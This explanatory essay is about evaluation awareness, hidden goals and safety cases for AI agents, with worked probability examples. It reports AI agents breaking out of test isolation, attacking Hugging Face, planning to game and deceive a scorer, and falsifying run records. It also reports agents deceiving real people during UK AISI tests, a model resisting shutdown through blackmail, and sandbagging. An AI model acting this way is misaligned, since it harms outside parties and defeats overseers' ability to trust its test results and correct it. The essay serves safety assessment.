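Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. The result comes from a single run and does not show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. But a tenfold rise within one run means that testers cannot assume a measurement of evaluation awareness taken early in training will hold for the finished model.

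Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The blackmail experiment is evidence that it does for some models, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse without its internal patterns for "fake" and similar ideas. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show about the model's behaviour outside those tests.

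#### How much clean tests can establish

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden harmful disposition. An agent without the disposition passes every test. An agent with it also passes whenever it recognises the test, and may misbehave when it does not. If *p* is the initial chance of the disposition, and *r* is the chance that an agent with the disposition misbehaves in any one test, then after *n* clean tests:

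P(disposition) = *p*(1 − *r*)^*n* / (*p*(1 − *r*)^*n* + 1 − *p*)

The assessor calculates *r* by multiplying the share of tests that the agent fails to recognise by the share of those unrecognised tests in which it misbehaves.

| Tests the agent fails to recognise | How often it misbehaves in those | Number of clean tests | Remaining chance of the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never has the occasion | Any number | 10% |
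| 1% | Always | 300 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% of the time | 300 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 1% of the time | 30,000 | 0.5% |

If the agent recognises every test, the results are the same whether or not it has the disposition, so they provide no evidence about it. If it fails to recognise one test in 100 and always misbehaves in those, 300 clean tests are good evidence that it lacks the disposition. The last two rows describe an agent that misbehaves only rarely even when it believes a situation is real, so the assessor needs 100 times as many tests.

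The remaining chance that the agent has the disposition can account for most of its failure probability. Suppose the disposition would lead the agent to leave the backup cooling switched off in the first real emergency. If there is still a 10% chance that the agent has it, the probability that the agent fails in that emergency is at least 10%, ten times the figure that 300 clean tests seemed to support.

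The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the agent. But all of a developer's tests may share a giveaway, such as an implausibly tidy inbox. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent knows the giveaway and recognises every test. If it doesn't, it fails to recognise 1% of tests and misbehaves in all of those. After 300 clean tests, the chance that the agent has the disposition is still about 5.5%. More tests with the same giveaway can't bring it below 5.3%, so new kinds of test would be more useful than repeating the old ones.

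Nobody can measure the initial 10%, and another assessor might start from 1% or 50%. In the second row of the table, 300 clean tests reduce the odds of the disposition about twentyfold, whatever the starting odds. But the assessor can calculate this reduction only by estimating how often the agent fails to recognise a test, perhaps from its written reasoning. If the agent sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it there, the estimate will be too high and the assessor will overestimate the reduction.

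#### People also behave better when someone is watching

Regulators accept evidence from cockpit observation and reactor simulators, even though pilots may fly more carefully when observed and reactor crews know when they are in a simulator. Rejecting an AI system's test results merely because the system knew about the tests would be inconsistent.

Being observed changes how much care most operators take, but not what they are trying to do. If crews make twice as many errors when nobody is watching, an analyst who measured a human error probability of 0.01 in the simulator should have used 0.02. That is a small correction in a field where estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. But if an agent never fails in tests because it recognises them, its measured failure rate is zero, and no multiplier can correct that. Regulators also do not rely on observation to deal with the few operators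 who want to cause harm.

A defender could answer that a plant can record everything an AI system does in service, so the system need never be unobserved. A system that behaves well whenever it expects someone to be watching would then behave well all the time. Testers could strengthen this effect by occasionally running tests on the live system, so that it could never tell whether an emergency was real.

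Monitoring is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on what happens after a problem is detected. If the agent leaves the backup off and the crew has time to start it, the agent gains nothing by misbehaving. If the fuel will overheat before anyone can respond, the recording can help investigators afterwards but can't prevent the damage.

### Do the failures seek out harm?

Like a saboteur, an agent with the goal of damaging the fuel could wait for a fault in the automatic system before acting. AI agents might also cooperate more easily than human saboteurs, who have to recruit colleagues and risk exposure each time, because copies of one model may all have the same goals from the start. Until recently this concern was mostly theoretical, but events in July 2026 provided some evidence for it.

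#### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw, but some targets could not be broken into that way, which the test's makers had not intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

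Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could get it to pass them. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

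The agents had already worked out the secret codes that served as proof of success. They did not submit the codes because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The attack was not a mistake in HRA's sense, because agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task they had been given. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few agents held back. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

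METR also looked for concealment and found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in falsifying the records of their own runs. About 7% falsified parts of them, apparently as small trials. Their stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

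These results are evidence about dependence between agents as well as about motive. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A plant that had used some of these agents to check the others would have gained little protection. However, the 533 were not typical of all the agents in the test, because they had already joined a forbidden exchange of messages.

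The investigation had several limitations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR could not run that model. It had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, to read most of the transcripts, and it acknowledges that it would have had difficulty telling whether Sol's analysis was deceptive. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The lack of evidence that agents tried to deceive people is therefore less conclusive than the evidence that they tried to deceive the scorer.

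#### UK AISI's tests in the same month

Later in July, UK AISI found similar behaviour in its own cyber tests. It reviewed 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two, both in one run. Most came from a single agent's sustained effort. The actions were so closely connected that an error rate of about 0.16 (19 actions divided by 122 runs) would not describe any agent.

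The instructions were partly to blame. The prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but OpenAI notes that the prompt did not explain what they could do with their access to the open internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* adds that faults in the setup led some agents to believe, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution.

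In some attempts, the agents tried to deceive real people. UK AISI had not told them to do this, and says that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage such behaviour but does not consider this a full explanation, since in some runs an agent broke the limits despite having the instructions it needed to succeed within them.

### Hidden goals and over-eager agents

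An agent can cause harm by pursuing an assigned task too aggressively or by pursuing a concealed goal of its own. The two can look alike in an incident report, but they differ in when the harm occurs. An over-eager agent breaks rules when this seems to help with the task, so it does so in tests as well as in service, and it usually has no reason to continue once it has succeeded. An agent with a hidden goal may break rules even when this doesn't help with the task, and it avoids doing so when it expects to be caught.

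The July incidents mostly fit the first description. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. The agents were pursuing a passing score, which was close to what OpenAI had asked for, and many of them wrote their plans down plainly. UK AISI also saw deception as a means of completing the task. Nobody had requested Astra's simulated attacks in September, but the published results do not show a separate goal behind them. The failures that OpenAI saw during internal use of its long-running model could also have come from persistence alone.

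One part of the Hugging Face case fits less well. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn about the scorer. One noted that an experiment would give the team information but end its own attempt, and decided that the sacrifice was rational. OpenAI had not asked the agents to help each other and had tried to prevent them from communicating. In that sense they had acquired an unintended goal, although they discussed it openly in their reasoning.

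The blackmail experiment with Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to showing behaviour that depends on being unobserved, because the model behaved worse when it was less able to recognise a test. But the researchers had altered the model, and the situation gave it a reason to resist being shut down, so the experiment does not show that the model had been waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

Over-eagerness is the easier problem for an assessor. All the July attacks took place during tests, so testing revealed the disposition, though the attacks harmed outsiders. A developer can give agents impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment, count how often they break the rules and use the result as an error probability for that condition. A plant can then reduce the risk by always giving the agent a permitted way to stop, such as handing over to the crew.

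The Hugging Face agents also knew they were being tested, but this did not make them behave well. They did what they thought the scorer would reward. A model may behave well in honesty tests because it recognises what the testers are looking for, yet still cheat in a test it thinks measures something else. Testers therefore learn most when the agent does not expect its conduct to affect its score.

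METR has called on AI companies to go further, The Decoder reports, by logging such incidents systematically and investigating what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how those motives arose in training. It would prefer that independent researchers do this work. Air crash investigators work in a similar way. Their investigation of the Germanwings crash established what the co-pilot had intended, which his test record had not.

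### Most failures are still ordinary errors

A practical objection is that looking for hidden goals distracts from more common problems. Agents did nothing out of scope in 112 of UK AISI's 122 runs. In the office-work tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 failed about a third of the time without any sign of bad intent. A company that wants to prevent accidents this year would probably achieve more by testing how its agents handle missing information than by looking for hidden goals.

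This is right about how assessors should spend most of their time, but the count of past failures cannot show that hidden goals are rare, because a well-hidden goal would not appear in the count until the agent acted on it. The importance of a hidden goal also depends on how much damage the agent could do, and one deliberate act at the worst moment may do more harm than thousands of small mistakes.

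#### Evidence from inside the model

Evidence about a model's internal workings may fill part of the gap, because it does not depend only on how the model behaves. Suppose a method of reading a model's internal values revealed half of all hidden harmful dispositions and never raised a false alarm. If it found nothing, the chance that the model had such a disposition would fall from 10% to about 5.3%, even if the model recognised every test.

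To know that the method finds half of such dispositions, researchers would have to test it on models in which they had deliberately planted some. They would also have to show that planted dispositions are no easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training. OpenAI similarly says that the results of its tests of Astra, whose written reasoning has become harder to monitor, underline the importance of developing ways to audit alignment that go beyond that reasoning.

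Internal evidence also helps the assessor estimate how often the agent recognises a test, which is the estimate the probability calculation needs most. If readings show ideas such as "fictional" in 99% of test runs and in almost no runs in ordinary service, the assessor should give the clean tests little weight. If the readings are the same in both, the clean tests deserve more weight.

### Safety cases for systems that may be misaligned

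Developers and governments have been adapting safety cases to the most capable general-purpose models since about 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call these adapted safety cases "alignment safety cases". They note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies, and that researchers at UK AISI have published sketches and templates for particular arguments.

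One of these templates argues that a model is unable to cause a certain kind of harm, such as a new type of cyberattack. This argument would suit an opaque system because, if it is true, the model's goals do not matter. However, the evidence is largely tests in which the model failed to do the harmful thing, and a capable model with a reason to appear weak could produce the same results by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) uses the term for what Astra did when researchers told it to evade monitoring. As the article's title indicates, developers can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks for their strongest models.

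#### Safe because nobody found a problem

Feakins and colleagues, who come from conventional safety engineering, object that most alignment safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. In such a case, the developer argues that the model is safe because testing found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to an engine, but to show that an aircraft is safe they can point to decisions throughout its development that made a crash less likely, rather than just to the fact that it did not crash in testing.

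Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start looking for hazards before they train a model, change the training if necessary, and keep the safety case up to date until the model is retired. They also disagree with Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments about an organisation's safety culture are relevant only to less capable systems. In their view, the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it may depend on a careful organisation around it.

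Their criticism applies to the probability example. Clean test results cannot reduce the initial 10% if the agent recognises every test, but evidence about how developers trained the agent might justify starting from a lower figure. For instance, a developer could try to show that no stage of training rewarded deception. This would be difficult at present, since Hilton and colleagues list how much current training encourages deception as an open question.

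OpenAI took a step in this direction in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI thus sought evidence before a training run as well as before release, although the evidence still came largely from how the smaller models behaved. For Astra's release in September, OpenAI combined its alignment tests with broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour in use.

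Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in METR's investigation, has criticised the whole safety-case approach. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that asking developers to argue that a system is safe harms how they think, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides worry that a company will write the document to confirm a decision it has already made. The danger is greater when a system may be hiding something, because a developer who hopes to find nothing wrong can easily stop looking too soon.

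#### Safety and security in one case

Feakins and colleagues also point out that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases apart, as nuclear plants do with error and sabotage, and that the methods do not transfer easily from one to the other. This separation is hard to maintain for a possibly misaligned agent, because the agent is both the operator whose errors the safety analyst estimates and the insider whose access the security staff must limit. A change that reduces the risk of error may increase the risk of sabotage, and vice versa. For example, giving the agent more access to the plant's instruments may reduce its errors, but also lets it see when the automatic system is out of service.

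Habli and colleagues offer a structure that could accommodate both. They treat the argument about a general-purpose model as one part of a larger argument about the system in which people use it. The model argument covers, among other things, whether the model can hide its behaviour until deployment or undermine oversight. Its evidence comes from evaluations, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave. The system argument covers the other protections, such as backups of a different design, monitoring and human oversight.

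With the failure rates used earlier, the loss of normal cooling occurs once in ten years and the automatic system fails on one occasion in 1,000. Suppose that after all the tests and audits there is still a 5% chance that the agent has a hidden disposition to leave the backup off. If the agent has no means of interfering with the automatic system or the normal cooling, and cannot tell when the automatic system is out of service, this disposition adds the following to the frequency of fuel damage:

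0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005 per year

If the agent can also switch off the automatic system, the last factor disappears and the figure rises 1,000-fold, to 0.005 per year. Reducing the 5% to 0.5% would lower either figure only tenfold, and assessors do not yet have a reliable way to do it. They do know how to check whether a switch is out of the agent's reach. If the agent needs access to that switch to do its job, they can rely only on the estimate of its goals.
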